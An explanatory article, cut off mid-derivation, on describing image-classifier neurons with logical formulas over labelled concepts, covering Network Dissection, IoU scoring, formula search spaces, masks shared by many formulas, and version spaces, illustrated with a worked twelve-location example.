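# Describing neurons with logical formulas over labelled concepts

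## How a neuron is compared with labelled concepts

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic function whose numerical settings come from training on examples. A neuron is a small computation inside the network that combines numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the whole network until its outputs are good enough, but nobody assigns roles to individual neurons, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a particular neuron responds to.

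Some methods compare a neuron with labelled concepts by measuring overlap. Researchers take images in which people have marked where the beds, roads or white surfaces are, and record where in those images the neuron is highly active. They then look for the label, or logical combination of labels, whose marked area best matches the active area. This gives a short description such as "bed" or "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas (2020) gave the second description to one neuron of an image classifier in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their method extends the one that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built for single labels in *Network Dissection*.

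### From activation map to mask

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces one value at every position. Researchers usually treat each filter, also called a channel, as one neuron, or unit. Its output for an image is a grid of numbers called the activation map. In VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, the last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 by 14 map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

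The human labels apply to individual pixels, so Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image. They use bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values, with closer values weighted more. The enlarged map is smooth, but it still contains only 196 independent numbers, so its outlines are blurrier than hand-drawn ones.

A label either applies to a pixel or does not, but an activation can take any value, so Bau and colleagues use a threshold to make activations binary too. For each unit, they choose the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the images. Because each unit has its own threshold, differences in scale between units do not matter. On a 14 by 14 map, 0.5 per cent is about one position per image on average. The positions are not spread evenly across images, though. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found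 in *Net2Vec* that even the best unit for a concept often had no activation above the threshold in images that contained the concept.

A location is one pixel in one image, and a unit "fires" at every location where its enlarged map passes the threshold. The unit's mask is the set of those locations across all the images. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) defines firing slightly more generally, as having an activation within a chosen range, but the top 0.5 per cent remains the common choice.

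### The labelled images

Researchers examine a unit on a set of images called the probing dataset, which are usually not the images the network was trained on. For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues merged five collections into a probing dataset named Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It has 1,197 labels of six kinds and, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), 63,305 images.

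| Kind of label | Number of labels | Average number of images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

(The six counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words occur under more than one kind.)

Objects, parts and materials are mostly labelled pixel by pixel, while texture labels and scene labels such as "bedroom" cover the whole image. For colours, a program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional words such as "left", and left out any label with fewer than ten images.

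One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". These overlaps matter much more when a method can combine labels than when it reports only one.

The vocabulary is the fixed list of available labels. Each concept in it has a mask, which is the set of locations where its label applies. Since the unit and the concept are now both sets of locations, we can compare them by counting locations.

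### One score per concept

The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (locations in both masks) ÷ (locations in at least one of the masks)

Intersection over union equals 1 when the masks coincide and 0 when they share nothing. It is strict, since two masks of equal size that share half their locations score only one third.

IoU ignores every location where neither mask holds. This matters because the unit is inactive at 99.5 per cent of locations, so if the score counted all the locations where unit and concept agree, a label that never applied anywhere would score 99.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues add up the intersections and the unions over the dataset before dividing, rather than averaging the scores for single images. They also leave out images that have no label of the relevant kind, because a photograph in which nobody marked materials may still contain wood.

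To label one unit, Bau and colleagues run every image through the network, find the threshold, form the mask, compute its IoU with every concept in the vocabulary and keep the concept with the highest score. This requires no further training. If the highest score exceeds 0.04, they call the unit a detector for that concept. To compare whole layers, they count how many different concepts have at least one detector and call this number unique detectors.

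The 0.04 cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the value as surprisingly low and unexplained. It is low, but a higher one would have disqualified many units. When Mu and Andreas applied the single-label method to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another image classifier, the best label for a unit scored 0.059 on average. If two masks of equal size have that score, they overlap in about a ninth of each mask's locations. Even the units that Bau and colleagues selected for display on their project page score only between 0.058 and 0.293.

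The score depends partly on size. If a concept covers 10 per cent of all pixels and a unit fires at 0.5 per cent of them, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even if the unit fires only where the concept is present.

### What Network Dissection found

Before Network Dissection (2017), researchers had described single units by inspecting them by hand. Network Dissection let them score every unit of a convolutional layer against the same list of labels. The 2017 results concern networks that are now old.

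Bau and colleagues tested whether people accept the labels. They showed raters fifteen image patches for each unit of AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of phrases that other people had written. In the first, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they cover only units for which people had already agreed on a description (194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first).

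The kind of concept a unit matches changes with depth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted those same units by type of concept in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 units matched colours and 2 matched objects. In the last layer, 12 of the 194 units matched colours and 114 matched objects.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match labelled concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which replaces its 256 outputs with 256 weighted mixtures of them. The next layer can be adjusted to undo the mixing, so that the network as a whole computes exactly what it did before. If concepts lay equally in all directions, the mixtures should match as many labels as the original units did. Instead, the number of unique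 detectors fell by 80 per cent. This is probably the best argument in the paper for looking at individual units at all.

Among the networks compared, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on single objects, which makes sense because a scene such as a kitchen can be recognised by the objects in it. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour.

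These findings all measure overlap, which does not establish that the network uses the unit. The 2023 critique includes this objection, though a follow-up study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), had already partly addressed it. In that study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They changed the threshold to the top 1 per cent and took labels from an image-segmentation model with 1,825 concepts instead of from human annotators. The segmentation model was itself imperfect, with a mean IoU of 23.4 per cent on objects. Among the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, again with a cut-off of 0.04.

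They then switched units off by forcing their output to zero. The network originally told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Removing the four units most important to that class, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered this to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Across all the scene classes, removing each class's twenty most important units reduced accuracy at telling that class from the others to an average of 53.0 per cent.

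So some of these units matter to the output. The experiment does not quite show that the snow unit matters *because* it responds to snow, since switching it off also removes whatever else it responds to. But Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched their labels more closely than other units, which suggests that the labels are not arbitrary.

A unit with a low IoU can evidently still be a decent detector of an object, even though it traces the object's outline badly. In the same paper, one unit matched "airplane" with an IoU of just 0.09, and the network had never received a label for airplanes. Yet when the unit was used as a simple test for whether a photograph from a different collection contained an airplane, its balanced accuracy was 85.6 per cent.

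### Where one label falls short

Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a unit might pass the cut-off for several concepts, but they kept only the top one for their analysis. Their examples include a GoogLeNet unit that fires for horses and dogs, and another that fires for white ellipsoids and jets. Fong and Vedaldi describe an AlexNet unit that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

A broader word would cover the last case, but some units respond to concepts that no broader word covers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an example from Dreyer and colleagues, who found a unit in the classifier ResNet50 that was highly active for lipstick and for wild boars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it fires for several unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units of ResNet-18 by hand, together with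 long formulas for them, and judged 31 per cent to be polysemantic. The percentage is rough because they had to judge which concepts counted as unrelated.

Polysemantic units also occur outside old image classifiers. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treats polysemanticity as one of the foundations of research on the internals of networks. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises most methods for describing neurons in language models because they still give each neuron a single description.

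The vocabulary also limits the results. *CoSy* (2024) points out that Network Dissection can only return labels that exist in the dataset, and Bau and colleagues had warned that a unit which matches an absent concept will score badly. In practice, the method returns the closest available label. It labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines". Mu and Andreas found a ResNet-18 unit whose best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, although the unit fires for sports fields in general, such as pitches, tennis courts and baseball stadiums. Another unit appears to respond to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, and its formula joins "cradle", "autobus" and "fire escape". Such a formula makes the unit look polysemantic, and readers have to look at the images to see what the concepts have in common.

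Conversely, one concept may involve many units. Fong and Vedaldi found that, for 75.7 per cent of concepts, a weighted combination of units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet outlined the concept at least as well as the best single unit did. A description of one unit therefore does not show how the whole network represents a concept such as beds.

### An example with twelve locations

Real masks cover millions of locations, so this invented example uses twelve. Suppose locations 1 to 6 are in a photograph of a bedroom, where a white bed covers 1 to 3, a white sofa covers 4, and the floor covers 5 and 6. Elsewhere in the dataset, a white wall covers 7 and 8, and a dark sofa covers 9. Locations 10 to 12 have no label. The vocabulary has four concepts, and the unit fires at locations 1 to 4.

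| Concept | Holds at | Locations shared with the unit | Locations in either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| bedroom | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| white | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| sofa | 4, 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

Locations 10 to 12 don't affect any of these scores, and adding more locations like them wouldn't either. The scores are much higher than real ones; even the score for "sofa" is five times the conventional cut-off.

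Network Dissection would report "bed" and discard the other concepts. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't explain location 4, where the unit fires and "bed" does not apply. "Bedroom" and "white" both apply at all four locations where the unit fires. Each also applies at two locations where the unit is silent, 5 and 6 for "bedroom" and 7 and 8 for "white", so their scores are equal. "Sofa" scores far lower than the others, but it does apply at location 4.

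A method that returns one label can't use any of this. Mu and Andreas let labels combine through AND, OR and NOT. Four labels allow a good number of combinations, and a vocabulary of a thousand allows far more than anyone could read. Some of these may fit a unit about equally well but suggest quite different things about it, so a researcher needs grounds for choosing which one to report.

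## What a concept formula is, and when two formulas describe the same thing

In the twelve-location example, "bedroom" and "white" each cover the unit's four locations and two others, but not the same two. So "bedroom AND white" holds only at locations 1 to 4, and its IoU is 1. The formula "(bed OR sofa) AND bedroom" holds at exactly the same four locations, so the example gives no reason to prefer either formula. But a reader will take the first to mean that the unit responds to white things in bedrooms, and the second to mean that it responds to furniture there.

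How often this happens depends on which formulas a method allows and on how many different masks those formulas can produce.

### Which formulas a search considers

Mu and Andreas define a formula as any concept in the vocabulary, or anything made by applying AND, OR or NOT to other formulas. A formula's mask comes from applying these operators separately at each location, so "L AND M" holds at a location if both L and M hold there.

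These rules put no limit on how deeply formulas can nest, so the full set is infinite. In practice, Mu and Andreas set a maximum length and build longer formulas by adding single concepts to shorter ones. La Rosa and Gilpin spell out three assumptions behind this way of working, which they say earlier research had adopted implicitly:

- No concept appears twice in a formula.
- A formula grows from left to right, one concept at a time. With four concepts, it has the shape (((A · B) · C) · D), where each dot stands for an operator.
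- An operator never makes a formula hold at a location where neither of its two parts holds. La Rosa and Gilpin call such operators 00-preserving, because they never turn two zeros into a one.

OR, AND and AND NOT all meet the last condition. Implication does not, because "bed implies white" is true wherever there is no bed, including at every unlabelled location. NOT on its own has the same problem. In the example, "NOT bed" holds at locations 4 to 12, shares only location 4 with the unit, and scores 1/12. Each additional unlabelled location would lower the score.

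Some of the formulas that Mu and Andreas published begin with NOT. They also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the formula for one of its units starts with "(NOT hyp:man) AND pre:man", meaning that the word "man" is absent from the second sentence and present in the first. Swapping the two terms gives "pre:man AND NOT hyp:man", which satisfies the assumption.

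The left-to-right rule is more restrictive. For example, no sequence of steps can produce "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". Under this rule, the last step in building any formula adds a single concept, say D. If the step is "OR D", the formula holds wherever D holds. If it is "AND D", the formula fails wherever D fails, and if it is "AND NOT D", the formula fails wherever D holds. None of this is true of "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", whichever of the four concepts comes last.

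The natural formula for a polysemantic unit that fires for white beds and brown tables is "(white AND bed) OR (brown AND table)", but the search cannot reach it. It can reach "(white AND bed) OR table", but it cannot then restrict the tables to brown ones without also restricting the beds.

Some formulas with only three concepts are missing too. "Bedroom AND NOT (white AND bed)" would cover everything in a bedroom except white beds. But AND NOT can only be followed by a single concept, and "(bedroom AND NOT white) AND NOT bed" removes too much, since it also excludes white sofas and brown beds.

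La Rosa and Gilpin consider distinct concepts and left-to-right building the strongest of the three assumptions, and think that dropping either would change the method in a major way. They suspect that describing units with several parallel roles would require formulas that are longer and not built strictly left to right. They list this as future work in their slides for the paper, along with operators that are not 00-preserving. They are cautious about these operators because they would first want evidence that networks learn the relationships they express at all.

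### How many formulas there are

With a vocabulary of *m* concepts and *o* operators, the number of formulas up to length *n* is:

number of formulas = sum over k from 1 to n of o^(k−1) × m × (m−1) × … × (m−k+1)

A formula of length k has m choices for its first concept, m − 1 for its second, and so on, because no concept may appear twice. Each of the k − 1 gaps between concepts takes one of the o operators.

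Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts for images. With three operators, these concepts form 1,105 formulas of length one, about 3.7 million of length two and about 12.1 billion of length three. The four concepts in the twelve-location example form 4, 36 and 216 formulas of those lengths, or 256 in all.

La Rosa and Gilpin give a much larger number for the setting of Mu and Andreas, 2.8 × 10^14, but it counts operations, and scoring one formula requires comparing many pairs of values. Their estimate that scoring every formula would take about 400 million hours, at 0.005 seconds each, seems to treat each operation as a formula. Even the largest vocabulary they test, with 1,198 concepts, gives only about 15 billion formulas up to length three. At their assumed speed, scoring these would take about 21,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years. That is still far too long for one unit in a layer of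 512, so a cleverer search is still needed.

### Reordering and logical equivalence

The count includes formulas that differ only in the order of their steps. For example, "bed OR sofa" and "sofa OR bed" count as two formulas. So do "(bedroom AND white) AND NOT sofa" and "(bedroom AND NOT sofa) AND white", although both select the white parts of bedrooms that are not sofas.

Reordering the concepts and operators in a formula can change its meaning. La Rosa and Gilpin report a unit for which "(table OR sink) AND white" scores 0.036 and "(white AND table) OR sink" scores 0.040. Both formulas use the same concepts and operators, but in the second a sink can be any colour.

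Two formulas are logically equivalent if they agree for every possible combination of labels, whether or not the combination occurs in the data. A harmless reordering always produces an equivalent formula, but formulas can also be equivalent without being reorderings of each other. For example, "(white AND bed) OR (white AND sofa)" is equivalent to "(bed OR sofa) AND white". The searched set excludes the first version because it repeats "white". Among left-to-right formulas with up to three distinct concepts, any two equivalent formulas differ only by a harmless reordering.

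Any three concepts give 54 written formulas of length three, which fall into 23 groups of equivalent formulas. The 256 formulas in the example therefore include only 120 that are logically different. By the same calculation, 1,105 concepts give 12.1 billion formulas, of which about 5.2 billion are logically different.

La Rosa and Gilpin remove some of these duplicates by numbering the concepts. When the search applies OR twice in a row, for example, it can add concepts only in ascending order, so after "3 OR 15" it can add concept 18 but not concept 7. They decided against checking each new formula for equivalence with every earlier one, because doing so would take more time than it saved.

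### Cells, and why so many formulas share a mask

Whether two formulas are logically equivalent does not depend on the images. Two formulas that differ only on certain combinations of labels will still have the same mask if those combinations never occur in the probing dataset. The easiest way to see how often this happens is to put all locations that carry exactly the same concepts into one group, called a cell.

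| Locations in the cell | Concepts that hold there | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | bed, bedroom, white | yes |
| 4 | bedroom, white, sofa | yes |
| 5, 6 | bedroom | no |
| 7, 8 | white | no |
| 9 | sofa | no |
| 10, 11, 12 | none | no |

All locations in a cell have the same labels, and a formula depends only on labels, so its mask contains either the whole cell or none of it. The mask never contains the unlabelled cell, because the operators return false when all their inputs are false. Each of the five labelled cells can be in or out, so the 256 formulas have at most 2^5 = 32 different masks, including the empty one.

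Working through all 256 by hand gives 26 of the 32:

| Length | Written formulas | Logically different formulas | Masks that no shorter formula has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 216 | 92 | 8 |
| Total | 256 | 120 | 26 |

So on average, almost ten written formulas share each mask, and more than four of them are logically different. Formulas of length three can't express six of the masks. One of these covers locations 5 to 9, which each carry exactly one of the labels "bedroom", "white" and "sofa". A left-to-right formula can't express that even with all four concepts.

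Cells also limit how well any formula can fit a unit. In the example, the unit fires at every location of two cells and nowhere else, so a perfect score is possible. If it fired at location 1 but not at 2 or 3, no formula over these four concepts could match it exactly, however long. Real units must often fire in only part of a cell, since their blurred outlines seldom follow the edges that annotators drew.

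The gap between the number of formulas and the number of distinct masks can be much wider than in the example. The simplest dataset that La Rosa and Gilpin use is Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street photographs with 25 concepts. Three operators and a maximum length of three give 126,025 formulas. Because no location has two labels and no concept may appear twice in a formula, AND always produces an empty mask and AND NOT never removes anything. Every formula therefore either has an empty mask or covers the same locations as one to three concepts joined by OR. There are 2,625 such combinations of concepts, so the 126,025 formulas produce only 2,626 distinct masks, including the empty one.

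Formulas with the same mask get the same IoU for every unit, and the same score under any other measure that compares only the masks. More data might distinguish them. In the example, "bedroom AND white" and "(bed OR sofa) AND bedroom" have the same mask because every bed and sofa in the bedroom is white and nothing else there is white. Adding a photograph of a brown sofa in a bedroom would give them different masks, because only "(bed OR sofa) AND bedroom" would hold on the sofa.

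### Clauses that the data never test

"Bed AND NOT sofa" holds at locations 1, 2 and 3, exactly like "bed". No location in this dataset is both a bed and a sofa, so "AND NOT sofa" removes nothing. The two formulas would differ in a dataset that included a sofa bed labelled as both.

The score is 0.75 with or without the clause "AND NOT sofa". The unit fires at one of the example's two sofa locations, but "bed AND NOT sofa" reads like a finding that it does not fire at sofas.

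La Rosa and Gilpin call such formulas degenerate and give "cat AND NOT dog" as an example. Their search records in advance which pairs of concepts never overlap. If a new concept never overlaps with the formula so far, the search sets the score for adding it with AND NOT to zero and so ignores the result. Most pairs of concepts in these datasets never overlap, so without this check a search could add an AND NOT clause that changes nothing to almost any formula.

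A clause can also be untested for part of a formula. For one unit, the usual search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". La Rosa and Gilpin found that no image in the dataset combines a ball pit with a dining room, so the clause has no effect on ball pits, even though the formula reads as if the unit responds to them only outside dining rooms. The clause does affect flowers, because some of them appear in dining rooms. A check for overlap between "dining room" and the whole of "ball pit OR flower" would therefore find some and miss the problem.

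Their own search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" for this unit. It has the same IoU, so the score is no reason to prefer it. La Rosa and Gilpin call this version correct, which seems slightly too strong, since the dataset contains no evidence about ball pits in dining rooms. But it is certainly the better one to report, because it applies the dining room exception only to flowers, where the images test it.

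AND and OR can also add untested clauses. In the example, every bed is in the bedroom, so "bed AND bedroom" has the same mask as "bed", and "bedroom OR bed" has the same mask as "bedroom". A check for pairs that never overlap will miss these cases, because one concept lies entirely inside the other. Of the 36 formulas with two concepts, 10 have the same mask as one of their concepts and another 4 hold nowhere. The simplest safeguard is to delete a clause and see whether the mask changes. If it doesn't, the deleted clause adds a claim that no image in the dataset can support. The ball-pit formula needs separate tests for ball pits and for flowers.

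### Richer vocabularies and operators

Several researchers have extended the language of formulas. Whether an extension can separate formulas that currently share a mask depends on whether it splits any cells.

For the language model, Mu and Andreas add an operator called NEIGHBORS, which applies to a single word. It is true if any of the five words closest in meaning to that word is present, as measured by GloVe, a standard table of word vectors. NEIGHBORS is shorthand for five concepts joined by OR. It lets a short formula cover a group of related words, but it still gives the same value for any two sentence pairs that have the same labels.

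Operators for relative position can distinguish pixels that have identical labels. Mu and Andreas mention ABOVE and BELOW as possibilities for future work, and La Rosa and Gilpin list relative position among the relationships that later research explored. For example, a CLOSE TO operator can keep only the chair pixels that have a table nearby. Two chair pixels with the same labels may then get different answers because their surroundings differ, so the argument from cells no longer applies.

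Adding labels can also split cells. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets researchers choose the concepts and uses a model to assign them to pixels, so they don't need a dataset with fixed annotations. They can include several sets of concepts at different levels of detail, such as objects, parts and colours, as long as no name appears in two sets.

Adding labels does not always let formulas describe more masks, though. Suppose we add "floor", which covers locations 5 and 6, and "wall", which covers 7 and 8, to the example. Each of those pairs is already a cell, so there are still at most 32 masks, even though the number of formulas up to length three rises from 256 to 1,176. A "pillow" label that covered only location 1 would be more useful, because it would split the cell that contains the bed.

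*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) replaces the simple logic of AND, OR and NOT with description logic, a family of languages for defining classes of things and the relations between them. For each of 64 neurons, a program receives a set of positive example images, a set of negative ones and, as background knowledge, a hierarchy of about 2 million classes taken from Wikipedia. The researchers link each image's labels to classes in this hierarchy. The background knowledge contains no relations other than those in the hierarchy, so most of the added range presumably comes from the class names rather than the more expressive logic.

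In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu (2022) also use a hierarchy, but they still compare masks. They link the object labels in Broden to WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a dog is an animal. A broader concept gets the union of the masks of the concepts below it, so "animal" covers every pixel labelled as a dog, a cat or any other animal, even though no annotator used the label "animal". This turns 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts.

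Like NEIGHBORS, the broader concepts are abbreviations for labels joined by OR, so they don't change the cells. Including them in a search of formulas of length three would give more than five times as many formulas as before, but no new distinctions between locations. However, the hierarchy can show which formulas are equivalent by definition, which the images can't. "Dog AND animal" has the same mask as "dog" in every dataset because all dogs are animals. "Bed AND bedroom" would no longer have the same mask as "bed" if someone added a photograph of a bed in a hospital ward.

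## Ordering formulas from specific to general, and how fit changes along the order

In the twelve-location example, "bedroom" holds wherever "bed" holds, and at three more locations besides. On these data, "bedroom" is therefore the more general of the two. Formulas also differ in two other ways that matter to a search, which gives three orders:

- Length is the number of concepts in a formula.
- Fit is the formula's IoU with the unit.
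- Generality depends on where formulas hold. Formula F is more general than G, and G more specific than F, if F holds wherever G does.

Length and fit are numbers, so for any two formulas, either one comes out ahead or they tie. Generality doesn't work like that. "Bedroom" and "white" have the same length and the same fit, but neither is more general, because each covers two locations that the other does not. Mathematicians call such a pair incomparable, and an order that allows incomparable pairs a partial order. A chain is a set of formulas without incomparable pairs, so its members can stand in a line from specific to general. Here is one:

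| Formula | Holds at | Length | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| bedroom AND white | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| bed OR sofa | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 2 | 0.80 |

The masks grow down the table, but the best score is in the middle.

### Generality in logic and in the data

"Bed OR sofa" is more general than "bed" by logic alone, since every bed is a bed or a sofa. The other steps in the chain hold only because the example's photographs contain no brown bed, which would satisfy "bed" but not "bedroom AND white", and no white wardrobe in a bedroom, which would satisfy "bedroom AND white" but not "bed OR sofa".

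We cannot order any two of the four single concepts by logic alone, because the labels themselves allow a bed outside a bedroom or a sofa that isn't white. In the data, we can order two of the six pairs, because everything labelled "bed" is also labelled "bedroom" and "white".

Adding images can break an inclusion that holds only in the current dataset, but it can't create one, because any location that violates the inclusion stays in the dataset. Logical inclusions still hold whatever images are added. The score depends only on the masks, so a search can use both kinds of inclusion, but the difference matters to someone who reads the formula as a claim about the unit.

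### What each operator does to a mask

Adding a concept with OR can only add locations to the mask, so it generalises. AND and AND NOT can only remove locations, so they specialise. (Any of them may also leave the mask unchanged.)

La Rosa and Gilpin describe these effects more exactly by distinguishing locations that carry one label from locations that carry several. AND removes every location with a single label, since one label cannot satisfy both sides. AND NOT removes only locations with several labels, because a location it removes must carry both the new concept and something from the existing formula.

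In the example, the unit fires only at locations with three labels (1 to 4), and the silent locations 5 to 9 have one label each. AND therefore removes every silent location a formula covers, while AND NOT can remove nothing but firing ones. Each of the 36 formulas of length two extends a single concept by one step, and comparing its score with that of its first concept gives these counts:

| Step | Raises the score | Leaves it unchanged | Lowers it |
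|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| AND | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| AND NOT | 0 | 2 | 10 |

AND NOT does better on real images, where units are often inactive at locations with several labels. Mu and Andreas judged the formulas of 88 units to be meaningful combinations of concepts, and ten of these formulas had the form "L AND NOT M". They call this form specialisation, which matches its place in the order, where "L AND NOT M" is more specific than L.

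A formula that uses both OR and AND may be neither more general nor more specific than the concept it started from. For example, "(bed OR sofa) AND bedroom" matches a sofa in a bedroom, which "bed" does not, but excludes a bed in a hospital, which "bed" matches. A longer formula is therefore not always narrower, even though extra words usually narrow a description in ordinary English.

### Version spaces

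Machine-learning researchers used the order from specific to general decades before anyone applied it to neurons. In 1982, Tom Mitchell described concept learning as a search through this order. The learner receives examples marked as belonging or not belonging to an unknown concept, and looks for a rule that classifies all of them correctly. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* defines the version space as the set of all hypotheses consistent with the examples.

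The set of rules consistent with the examples may be very large, but the learner can keep only its most specific and most general members. Any rule between a specific member and a general one is also consistent, because it covers every positive example, as the specific member does, and avoids every negative example, as the general member does.

We can apply this to the unit by treating the four firing locations as positive examples and the other eight as negative ones. Of the 120 logically different formulas with up to three concepts, ten fit perfectly. Under logical generality, three of the ten are most specific:

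- bedroom AND white
- (bed OR sofa) AND bedroom
- (bed OR sofa) AND white

Five are most general:

- (bedroom AND white) OR bed
- (bedroom AND sofa) OR bed
- (white AND sofa) OR bed
- (white OR sofa) AND bedroom
- (bedroom OR sofa) AND white

The remaining two formulas, "(bed OR white) AND bedroom" and "(bed OR bedroom) AND white", lie between "bedroom AND white" and "(bedroom AND white) OR bed". Leaving them out only shortens the list from ten formulas to eight, but the same method can summarise an enormous set if most of its members lie between others.

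All ten formulas have the same mask, so only new images can distinguish them. If a researcher adds an image of a brown sofa in a bedroom and the unit fires there, only three formulas still fit: "(bed OR sofa) AND bedroom", "(white OR sofa) AND bedroom" and "(bedroom AND sofa) OR bed". If the unit does not fire, only the other seven fit. Using the logical differences between the formulas seems a sensible way to choose images for a follow-up test, and it requires no other information.

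A version space, however, contains only formulas that fit perfectly. If the unit were silent at location 3, "bedroom AND white" would still score 0.75, but the version space would be empty. Locations 1 to 3 belong to the same cell, so no formula over these labels would be consistent with all twelve locations. Real units score so much lower that their version spaces are almost certainly all empty, and an empty version space doesn't help in choosing between a formula that scores 0.05 and one that scores 0.15.

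One fix, proposed by Hirsh in *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency*, is to also keep concept definitions that miss some of the data by a small amount. His method assumes that a slight change to the description of any bad example would make it a good one. That might be true of a firing pixel just outside the edge of a bed, where the blurred activation map has spilled over, but it would not be true of the many beds at which a "bed" unit never fires.

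### Refinement operators

A version space describes which hypotheses remain, but a learner also needs a refinement operator to move from one hypothesis to another. The idea comes from the Model Inference System, described by Shapiro (1981) in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, which infers logical theories from true and false facts. When a theory implies something false, the system finds the hypothesis responsible and removes it. When the theory fails to imply something true, the system adds more specific versions of hypotheses it removed earlier.

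Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng report in *Subsumption and Refinement in Model Inference* that Shapiro defines a refinement of a sentence as a larger sentence that the original implies. Shapiro's sentences are rules, and a general rule implies a more specific one. For example, "the unit fires at beds and sofas" implies "the unit fires at beds". The direction is opposite for the concepts themselves, where the specific "bed" implies the more general "bed OR sofa".

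A refinement operator takes a sentence and returns some of its refinements. Applying it repeatedly produces a chain of refinements, and the operator is complete in the strong sense if such chains lead from every sentence to all its refinements. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng showed that one of Shapiro's operators misses some sentences he believed it would reach, because the only routes to them pass through sentences with redundant parts, which the operator excludes. They later proved, in *Existence and Nonexistence of Complete Refinement Operators* (1994), that an unrestricted space of rules with variables has no ideal operator, meaning one that is complete, produces finitely many refinements at a time, and makes each refinement strictly more specific than the original.

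Concept formulas avoid that impossibility because the vocabulary is finite and the formulas have no variables. With 1,105 concepts and three operators, any single concept has exactly 3,312 extensions. However, the usual search adds one concept at a time, so it can't always reach a more specific formula from a more general one. For example, "(bed OR sofa) AND bedroom" is longer and more specific than "bedroom", but the search can't reach it from "bedroom". It has to start from "bed" or "sofa", generalise to "bed OR sofa", and then specialise by adding "AND bedroom".

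A neuron formula may become more specific or more general as it grows, whereas in Shapiro's setting every refinement is both larger and more specific.

### Discarding formulas when the fit is imperfect

A generality order is useful in practice because one failure can rule out many hypotheses. Inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that grew from work such as Shapiro's, relies heavily on this. According to the survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), if a rule misses a positive example, a learner can ignore all its specialisations, which must miss the example too. If the rule covers a negative example, the learner can ignore all its generalisations. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) calls these specialisation and generalisation constraints, and shows that specialisation constraints are sound, since they remove only rules that also miss a positive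 example.

Both constraints depend on requiring a perfect fit. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) shows how a single wrong label can make them fail. In its example, a learner has to work out which trains are eastbound, but one train, which has only a long car, is wrongly marked as eastbound. A rule that requires a short car covers every train marked eastbound except that one, so a strict learner rejects the rule and all its specialisations, including the correct rule.

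For a real neuron, strict constraints would discard every formula rather than just one rule, because every formula misses some locations where the neuron fires and covers some where it doesn't.

There is still a limit on how much a formula's fit can improve as the formula becomes more specific. "Sofa" covers one of the unit's four firing locations, so specialising it can't raise its fit above 0.25. Bounds of this kind make pruning possible again when the aim is the best fit instead of a perfect one. The limit applies only while the formula keeps getting more specific, because adding a single OR can raise it.

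### When a step raises the score

To see what a step does to the IoU, suppose the unit fires at n locations, and a formula covers i of them as well as e silent ones. La Rosa and Gilpin write the score in a form that makes the next steps easy:

IoU = i ÷ (n + e)

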